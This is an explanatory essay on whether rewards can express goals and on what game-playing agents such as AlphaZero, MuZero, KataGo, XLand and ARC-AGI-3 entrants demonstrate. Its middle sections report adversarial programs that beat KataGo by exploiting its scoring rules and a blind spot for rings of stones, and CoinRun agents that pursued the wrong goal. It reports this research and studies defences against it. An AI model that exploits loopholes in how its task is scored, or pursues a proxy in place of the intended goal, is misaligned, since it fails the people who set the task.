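Some goals concern what a person could do, whether or not she ever does it. A hiker may want to be able to turn back at every point on her route. Parents may want their child to have a choice of careers at eighteen, without minding which she chooses. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate drew attention to such goals in 2023.

Suppose the hiker crosses a bridge and walks on to a hut. In one world the bridge still stands, and in another it collapsed silently behind her. Her observations and actions are the same in both, so any reward calculated from her history is also the same, even if it depends on the whole history. But she could have turned back only in the first world. Bowling and colleagues' theorem does not cover her goal, because it treats goals as preferences between histories.

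The problem is easier if the designer knows the environment. They can work out which states the hiker could return from, include the condition of the bridge in the state, and penalise her for entering a state with no way back. The reward then depends on a calculation about that particular environment, which somebody would have to repeat for the next mountain. The parents' calculation would be much harder because they would have to know which careers will exist.

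### Reward as a notation

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards with sentences, treating a reward as notation and the preference it represents as its meaning. Different rewards can represent the same preference, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have the same meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward in an environment doubles all the totals, but the ranking of policies stays the same, so the new rewards have the same meaning as the old ones.

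Adding rewards for progress can change which behaviour is best. Someone training to run a marathon in under four hours might give herself a point for each minute by which she beats the previous day's time. If she loses no points for slower days, she can collect points indefinitely by alternating between slow and fast runs. If she loses a point for each minute by which she is slower, the gains and losses cancel, and her total depends only on her first and last times. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards must cancel in this way to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

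Abel and Ho describe a range of goal notations with different strengths. Markov rewards suit efficient planning methods but express fewer preferences than many other notations. The reward-producing programs that Davidson and colleagues used for invented games can refer to sequences of events and build large goals out of small ones. Notations with the same meaning can also differ in usefulness. Someone who wants to eat out less may do better to start with "cook at home more", because planning one dish is easier than listing restaurants to avoid.

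Their comparison helps separate two objections to the reward hypothesis. The first is that a person may have a definite preference that a particular notation cannot express, like the visitor with his two meals. A richer notation solves this. The second is that a person may not yet have a definite preference to express in any notation, like the student who has not learned to love classical music. Abel and Ho speculate that every account of goals that relates them to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference. Even if they are right, people might not have those preferences before they act.

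### Whether the awkward preferences are mistakes

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people pursue a goal is different from the goal itself, and that their theorem assumes only that goals can be expressed rationally. A defender of the reward hypothesis can go further and argue that preferences that violate the axioms are mistakes, so a reward need not express them.

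The argument is strongest for transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B. She would end up with B again, but with less money.

The best-known challenge to independence is the puzzle that Allais put to Savage. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs. Savage corrected his answers, but others have kept theirs after hearing the explanation because they value certainty for its own sake.

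The company that tossed a coin is open to a similar criticism. Once the coin has landed tails, the company faces the bold plan's full 3% risk, which it would have refused without the coin. It must then abandon its plan or take a risk it rejects. This objection is good when the company makes one decision, but weaker if the limit applies to the average over a thousand lorries, since a regulator may care about the total number of accidents rather than the risk of each journey.

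Defenders often respond to strict priorities by pointing out that people who claim to put safety before everything still drive to the shops. But these people may have the goal they claim and fail to live up to it. Anyone who has separated goals from behaviour to deal with the psychologists' evidence cannot then treat behaviour as proof of goals here.

Wanting fish once and pasta once breaks the fifth axiom, but it is not a mistake. The defender of the hypothesis therefore has to include what the visitor ate for lunch in the state, instead of criticising the visitor. This works well when the designer knows which parts of the past matter. If nobody knows, the only safe state is the entire history, and the hypothesis becomes nearly trivial again.

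The charge of error is least convincing for completeness. The woman who cannot compare law with nursing may choose nursing because the application is due on Friday, and still think that neither career is better. This counts against a possible defence, that she has to choose one and her choice will reveal which she prefers. Sutton's hypothesis was about everything people mean by goals and purposes. If defenders exclude her goals because she cannot compare them, they are defending a narrower claim about people who have already compared all their options.

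## What agents that master one game demonstrate

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so players do not have to decide whether winning can be compared with some other good. The best-known programs that mastered such games date from 2016 to 2019, and they are still the clearest evidence that a machine can reach superhuman skill by learning from a reward. How much each program demonstrates depends on what it learned and what its designers supplied.

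AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016. It had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger than AlphaGo without using any human games, and AlphaZero extended nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

### How AlphaZero learned

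*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's neural network, which takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's result. The network's parameters are random at the start, so its first estimates are worthless.

Before each move, the search simulates many continuations from the current position. In each one it favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, p, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried. It then gives every move a new probability, π, according to how often the simulations chose it. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually a better guide than p.

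The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Finally, it adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity, to which Silver and colleagues add a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over all moves a

The first part is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search changes these to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the second part is 1.19. It would fall to 0.64 if the network agreed with the search. After many such adjustments the network makes better guesses, which improve the next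 searches and the targets they provide, without anyone having to tell the program which moves are good.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. That figure somewhat understates the computation involved, since 5,000 specialised processors were generating practice games throughout. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. During training, it discovered the twelve most common human openings on its own.

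AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, which it used to represent the board and the moves, to work out every position in its search and to score the finished game. They used the same training method for three games but trained a separate network for each, so each network could play only one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### What MuZero learned for itself

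AlphaZero needed the game's rules to look ahead, because it used them to compute the exact position each move would lead to. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model of the game instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes the three functions MuZero learns. The first turns an observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third uses an internal state to predict promising actions and the eventual result. With these functions, MuZero can search through internal states without running the game itself.

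These internal states are trained only to predict rewards, results and good actions accurately. They need not resemble the real states of the game, and they can leave out anything on the screen that is irrelevant to those predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It played as well as a program using the true rules even when both had ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is the score of a human tester. It failed at some of these games, however, and scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points come only after a long series of correct moves.

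In terms of the Markov decision process, MuZero learned P, the rule for what happens next, and its own representation of the states. Its designers still supplied the actions, the reward and the game itself, and MuZero learned how chess works by playing it in a program that enforced the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped the method would lead to applications in the real world, where no perfect simulator exists. But their version assumed that an action always has the same result in the same state, and they did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

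### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Two programs from 2019 played video games in which much of the map is hidden and all the players act at once. Their designers had to decide what the programs could observe and how fast they could act, and also changed parts of the games.

OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of each visible unit, rather than the screen image, and it acted about seven times a second. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts controlled which items it bought. The reward included points for intermediate gains such as gold and kills as well as for winning, since an untrained agent would learn little from a single result at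 the end of a long game. After practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, under similar restrictions.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. It began by imitating nearly a million recorded human games, and its training opponents included programs whose only task was to find its weaknesses. It received a list of units and their properties instead of an image. Players had complained that an earlier version could view all visible parts of the map at once and act in inhumanly fast bursts, so DeepMind gave the final version a movable camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds.

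The restrictions on OpenAI Five show that even a video game, which is already a computer program, may need simplifying before an agent can master it. AlphaStar needed fewer changes to the game but much more help from human examples.

### What games provide

All these games have exact rules, so a computer can run them. Losing harms nobody, and the game can be restarted at any time, so an agent can practise almost without limit. MuZero used 20 billion frames for its main Atari results, which is about ten and a half years of play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per game, or 39 days, and reached a median human-normalised score of 731%. Someone starting a business cannot do ten years of practice runs or go back to an earlier point and try again.

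The result of a game is undisputed, even if the players disagree about why one of them lost. In two-player games, self-play also provides an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage of training. A beginner who could play only against a world champion would lose every game and learn little from most of them.

Outside games, mathematics with a proof checker shares most of these properties, and bringing up a child has none of them.

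### A trick that beats superhuman programs

KataGo, a freely available Go program far stronger than AlphaGo was, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass.

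The first attacker exploited the scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both sides pass, and human players then usually agree which of the remaining stones are dead. KataGo had trained under rules for computer play, which leave out this step. The attacker left some hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A human referee would probably have given KataGo those games. Even in Go, the formal rules can differ from the game as people play it, and a program that looks for ways to win may exploit the difference.

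Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo used ten million.

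Human amateurs can easily beat this attacker, even though they lose to KataGo and KataGo loses to the attacker. People can also use the attacker's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

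KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the defended version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested KataGo after much more of this practice, and also tested two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case KataGo was missing the rings because its network examines small areas first.

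| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker | Search steps per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. Another attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Most of the successful attacks still involved a ring, often with a slightly different shape or different stones inside it. A person can explain to a beginner how to avoid all of them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that neither side would create.

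KataGo's failure lay in what it learned, not in how Go was formalised, since the rules cover rings of stones as exactly as any other formation. An agent can have a superhuman record in a completely specified environment and still lack a concept that beginners have, because a win rate measures skill only against the opponents and positions the agent meets.

The programs remain extremely strong against ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but he started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He chose this handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. KataGo won the first game after an unusual second move. Shin thought the move was slightly bad, but it made a month of his preparation useless. He adapted and won the next two. Pelrine,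 a much weaker player, had given KataGo nine stones and won. The comparison is rough because the matches took place years apart. The 2024 results also do not show whether the trick would still work on the version Shin played.

### A moved paddle and a moved coin

Agents can also fail when no opponent is looking for their weaknesses. In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious trained an agent to play a version of *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. When they moved the paddle up the screen by an amount a person would hardly have noticed, the agent's score fell sharply.

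Quentin Delfosse and colleagues tested this more widely in 2025 with a large set of altered Atari games. They included changes that made games easier, because a drop in score on a harder game proves little. Agents trained by several methods did much worse on the easier versions, but people did not. In *Pong*, for example, agents had learned to rely on the position of the opponent's paddle, which usually follows the ball. When the opponent stopped moving after each shot, the game became easier for a person, but the agents began to miss the ball.

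These agents had learned a single game from nothing, whereas a person already knows a great deal about balls. As long as the ball and the opponent's paddle moved together, the agents could not learn from the reward which of them mattered. A high score in one fixed environment therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned which objects matter. Agents trained across many games have less opportunity to rely on such coincidences.

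The same problem can affect goals. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program can generate any number of levels, so an agent cannot just memorise a route. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then placed it elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

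The agents received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was what the designers wanted them to do, so a theorem about whether a suitable reward exists would not have revealed the problem. In every training level, however, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. The agents could have learned either goal, and they learned to reach the end. When Langosco's team moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

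In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to make better use of such rare levels. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets. An agent that ignores a misplaced coin has high regret on that level, so if training selects for high regret, the agent will practise the level repeatedly, even if it is only one in a thousand. In simple grid worlds, this worked better than choosing levels at random, although it did not always find the best policy. The method needs a generator that can produce levels in which pursuing the wrong goal does not achieve the intended one. For CoinRun, the generator must be able to move the coin, but for a teacher's work, someone would first have to think of the situations in which good teaching and good exam results diverge.

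### General methods or prepared problems

Many researchers conclude from the successes that search and learning are general methods, and that games were just a convenient place to test them. Sutton argued in a 2019 essay that, over the history of AI, methods that improve with more computing power have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge, and he named search and learning as the two methods that improve this way. Chess supports his argument, because Stockfish judged positions by features that human experts had chosen and tuned over decades, and AlphaZero beat it without them. Designers also had to supply less with each system from AlphaGo to MuZero. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three of its games, apart from an adjustment for the typical number of legal moves, and MuZero extended the approach to video games without being given their rules.

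Others think that the designers had already done the difficult part by choosing activities that were formal to begin with. Dreyfus made this point about programs that succeed where someone has settled what is relevant. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) made a similar argument from within games research in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*. They wrote that if an agent receives a perfect model in advance, "a massive chunk of the problem is effectively solved by the model". They noted that games had not led to general intelligence as many researchers once hoped, and that the field's interest had moved to language models. They proposed games whose rules, rewards and actions can change without warning. A rook might start to move like a bishop, or a player in the middle of backgammon might have to switch to draughts with the remaining pieces.

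MuZero is a good answer to part of this criticism, because it started without a model and learned one accurate enough to plan with. It does not answer the rest, because people gave every program in this history its list of actions, its measure of success, and a copy of the activity in which it could fail safely. The programs' success is strong evidence against the idea that skill requires written rules of skill, and it supports the claim that reward can produce complex abilities. It is hardly evidence about whether someone can write down a reward for friendship or a career, because nobody had to do anything like that for Go.

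Shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, Venkatesh Rao argued in *Human-Complete Problems*, an essay on his blog Ribbonfarm, that the program had not shown it was better than Lee at making a living as Lee Sedol. He drew on the writer James Carse's distinction between finite games, which people play to win, and infinite games, which they play in order to keep playing. Go is a finite game, while making a living is an infinite one. Lee's living involved beating other people at Go, but Rao thought it probably also included winning awards, taunting opponents, respecting his elders and drinking tea.

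This test is unfair to machines, since no other person could make a living as Lee Sedol either. Rao did not claim that infinite games are beyond machines. He thought every such activity contains a largest part that someone could turn into procedures, and left open whether anything remains outside it. He considered a machine that could keep inventing new finite games from whatever it encounters, and thought it might lack the wish to.

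Winning at Go can be part of making a living without being good evidence of the ability to make one. Lee retired from professional play in 2019 and gave the strength of AI as a reason, so stronger programs changed what he wanted from his career. By contrast, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin earned 250 million won and a luxury car for playing three games against a program that he does not think anyone can beat on equal terms.

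## How agents fare in unfamiliar and endlessly generated games

Researchers moved the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels so that agents would miss it less often, but they had to know that the coin was the thing to move. Since 2019, several groups have tried to rely less on such knowledge by building programs that keep generating new games and levels for an agent to train on. They hope an agent trained on enough variety will cope with games it has never seen.

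### Choosing the next task

A generator can produce endless levels, but most will be impossible or trivial for the current agent. In 2019, Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber published POET, which tackles this problem for a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses. POET keeps a collection of courses, each with its own agent. It periodically alters a course, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump, and keeps the result only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. It also tests agents on each other's courses and replaces a course's agent when another does better.

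In POET, one agent learned to cross flat ground while dragging a knee. Its descendant on another course had to stand up to clear stumps, and when POET moved it back to flat ground, it did better than the original agent. POET eventually solved courses that the same learning method could not solve from scratch. However, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) point out in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* that POET and its improved 2020 version need a great deal of computation and offer no clear way to apply what the agents have learned to an unseen course.

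Many later methods choose tasks by regret, the shortfall in reward that Abdel Sadek's team used to pick out levels with a misplaced coin. Regret is zero on impossible levels, where no agent could get any reward, and on levels the agent has mastered. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) used regret to choose levels and instructions together. Their levels are small grids of rooms containing keys, balls, squares and doors, and a typical instruction is to go to a ball and then to a red square. They write each instruction as a reward machine, a short chain of stages that advances when the right event happens and gives a reward of 1 at the end.

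If a program picks the level and the instruction separately at random, most pairs are impossible, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level with no doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. Those trained on high-regret pairs did far better, including on 150 problems the team had designed by hand. One version started with a single room, one object and a one-step instruction, and made all its harder problems by repeatedly editing earlier ones. It still performed well on the hand-made set.

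Regret depends on scores, which can hide progress. Pantè and colleagues describe a team of simulated soldiers in StarCraft that gained a clear advantage in numbers, then panicked and lost to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, the same as that of a team that never fired a shot. The researchers showed recordings of the matches to a video-capable language model, which recommended more practice on the same task, and the win rate then rose to about 80%.

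DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, applied the idea to a three-dimensional world with several players. Its goals are combinations of simple relations, such as a purple ball being near a yellow pyramid, and the agent receives its goal at the start. DeepMind trained the agents on about 700,000 different games, favouring tasks that they could do some of the time. The trained agents earned at least some reward in nearly all the generated games held back from training, and they could play simple forms of hide and seek and capture the flag. When they had not learned how to reach a goal, they often moved objects about until the goal was met.

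Its successor, AdA, followed in 2023. DeepMind added rules that the agent might have to discover, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch, which gave about 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA gets several tries at each task and remembers the earlier ones. On held-out tasks that people had designed, it improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players did. This is a much better result than mastery of one game, because AdA had to find out how each new task worked, although it had practised doing so in the same kind of world, with the same controls.

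In OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, a language model writes new tasks from scratch instead of assembling them from a fixed list of ingredients. It describes each task in words, then writes the program for the world, the reward and the test of success. The model compares the task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it seems uninteresting. A simulated robot trains on each accepted task, and the result influences the next proposal. Its developers measured progress by how many interesting new tasks the system generated and learned, which is less demanding than a test on tasks from elsewhere. Pantè and colleagues add that the method works only in simulators that let a program write new environments as code.

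### Learned worlds and commercial games

Programmers wrote the simulator in all these systems, whereas DeepMind's Genie learns one from video. DeepMind trained the first version, from early 2024, on recordings of two-dimensional platform games with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. The model inferred a small set of actions that could account for the change from each frame to the next. Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a three-dimensional world that a user can walk through in real time. The world stays consistent for a few minutes, and the user can type changes to it, such as making it rain. Google opened a prototype to some subscribers in January 2026 and limited each world to 60 seconds.

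Genie supplies something like P in the Markov decision process, the rule for what happens next, but it does not supply a reward. It differs from MuZero, which learned its model of chess while playing against the real rules and so could correct its mistakes. If Genie generates a door that opens when a real one would be locked, an agent training inside that world cannot detect the error.

DeepMind's SIMA plays commercial video games from the screen image, with a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as climbing a ladder. The 2024 version learned from recordings of people playing and mostly completed short tasks. SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses the language model Gemini to interpret longer instructions and work out the steps. It did much better than the 2024 version in games it had not been trained on, including a research version of Minecraft. DeepMind reported that it still had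 a short memory and struggled with long tasks.

DeepMind also placed SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3. Gemini proposed tasks and marked the attempts, so nobody had to write tasks or a scoring formula for each world. SIMA 2 learned from those marks without further human demonstrations. An attempt succeeded if Gemini accepted it, and Gemini had learned its standard largely from human writing. This set-up saves people the work of specifying goals, but it doesn't explain what makes one goal better than another.

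### Two definitions of open-endedness

Researchers call many of these systems open-ended. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined the term precisely, using an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of items, such as levels, designs or strategies. After seeing the first t items, the observer predicts item T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

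- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is some T′ beyond T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). What the observer knows now becomes a worse guide to the more distant future.
- Learnability: for a given T, the error ℓ(t, T) falls as t increases. Watching for longer helps.

A metronome fails the first condition and random noise fails the second. The history of aircraft design might meet both for an engineering student, but only the first for a mouse. A generator that is open-ended for a newcomer can therefore stop being so once the newcomer learns its patterns.

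Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can meet both conditions without getting better at anything. A program that drew ever more elaborate wallpaper might do so. They propose to measure how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward, and they work this out for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action with an unknown payoff. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

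B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

Here A is the action, θ is the unknown part of the environment and I(θ; A) is the information the action carries about θ. Suppose one of eight slot machines pays 1 every time and the others pay nothing. Picking at random earns 1/8 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires knowing which machine pays, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and more information cannot raise the reward any further.

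Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows in proportion to the time spent. They prove that no bandit with a finite set of N actions is open-ended, because naming an action never takes more than log₂ N bits. Several familiar bandits with infinitely many actions aren't open-ended either. One that is open-ended has an endless row of switches, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them at each step. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% are worth turning on. The agent sees the total value of the switches it turned on, with some noise. However many good switches it has found, it can do better by investigating more. The result still holds if the reward can only be 0 or 1.

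This theorem does not rule out open-ended tasks for an agent with a fixed keyboard, because it treats each action as a complete decision. One press on a 100-key keyboard can carry at most 6.6 bits, but a text of 300 keystrokes can carry nearly 2,000, and texts can be longer. Whether a task is open-ended depends on whether longer and better-informed sequences keep earning more reward, which the number of keys does not determine. If a generator limits the length and size of its tasks, the set of problems is finite and an agent could in principle learn them all. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues set such limits in training, with five-step instructions and six rooms.

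Zhu and Van Roy define open-endedness differently from the critics in earlier sections. Roli and his co-authors had in mind uses for an engine block that nobody has defined, and Millgram had in mind ends that a person did not have before. The row of switches meets Zhu and Van Roy's definition even though one sentence can describe the whole environment, every discovery in it is of the same kind, and the reward never changes. XLand can likewise combine its relations in more ways than anyone could try, but it cannot produce a task in which the agent has to apologise to another player.

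The critics are therefore right about generators with a fixed task language. Their case against OMNI-EPIC is weaker, because it writes environments in a general programming language, which can describe any computable environment, including those with relations that no designer anticipated. In practice, it is limited by what its simulator can represent and by which tasks its language model proposes and rates as interesting. Nobody has shown that such a generator keeps producing worthwhile tasks for very long.

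### Rules that change without warning

Samothrakis and colleagues think that most work on open-ended games misses what makes the world difficult. They say reinforcement learning researchers usually use "open-ended" to mean a series of fixed environments that resemble each other, whereas economists use it to mean that events occur with no statistical relation to what came before. A poker player does not know the next card but can calculate its probability, because the contents of the pack are known. When nobody can calculate a probability, economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

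Samothrakis and colleagues apply this term to the games they propose, whose rules can change without warning. The player does not know which game is under way, or even which games are possible. They would test an agent that has learned ordinary chess first on close variations, such as a random starting position or a larger board, and then on a different game, such as poker. The agent would see five to ten demonstration games and have no simulator for searching ahead.

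They expected learning from statistics to fail at this. To illustrate, they trained a small, standard neural network on a simple pattern with a stretch missing. Its squared error was about 0.01 where it had seen data and 0.29 in the gap, which they think a person would fill in easily. This result is fair evidence about a small network, but not about later language models.

The proposal also has a logical difficulty. Somebody has to program the changes, so for the designer they are just more transitions in a larger environment with fixed rules. An agent that practised on thousands of such games would come to expect rooks to change their moves, and the games would no longer be unfamiliar to it. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping their games secret. A related problem, identified in the abstract for the ICML workshop talk *Endless Frontiers?*, is that the features that make a good benchmark,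 such as a tightly defined task, also produce brittle agents.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation released the most thorough test of this kind in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell, and the game waits until the player acts. Players get no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The prompt for AI models states only that they are playing a game and should win it.

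The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that pursue goals. To keep the games distinct, the designers looked for single programs that could solve two games, and considered the games too similar if such a program was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Random play should win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, except on the easy first levels.

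To check that people could solve the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidates at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game once, without instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level. This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person does not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

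The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that an AI system completes, it is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is roughly the median for people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. A cap prevents one lucky shortcut from raising the total much. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%.

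The measure counts only actions that affect the game, so a system can think for any length of time without penalty. The foundation chose it to penalise trying every possible action. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best programs relied largely on searching through many possible actions, and the winner scored 12.58%.

At launch, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% under others.

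ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code of its own, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Under the more favourable conditions, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Once Astra had worked out how a game behaved, it usually played at least as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

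### How much the harness contributes

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In early tests on one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model run code to search its record of past moves. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The Duke team had developed its harness on three public games. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a harness made for particular games partly reflect the skill of its makers, and left such harnesses out of its official scores.

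In July, OpenAI pointed to a different problem with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh at every step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that fair comparisons require a single approach without provider-specific settings.

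The foundation has since adopted both approaches, and ARC Prize labels each result with the harness that produced it. The Standard harness is the same for all models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations with the provider's own tools. Astra's scores on the same private games differ greatly between the two:

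| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and more than 61 with no reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, but it gives the model continuity from one action to the next, which the human testers already had. The higher score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard score measures a narrower ability to continue a task from one's own written notes. On the Standard harness, low effort scored worse than none, perhaps because a model that reasons less in private puts more of its thinking into the notes it keeps.

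The harness explains only part of the progress. With retained reasoning and summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. With similar help, Astra scored above 96% on the private games at every effort level. But the press often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

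This dispute is a practical version of Demski and Garrabrant's question about whether a notebook belongs to the agent or to its world. The rules of the 135 games do not settle it. Someone formalising an activity must decide what the agent remembers as well as what it sees and does, and here that decision changed scores by at least a third of the scale.

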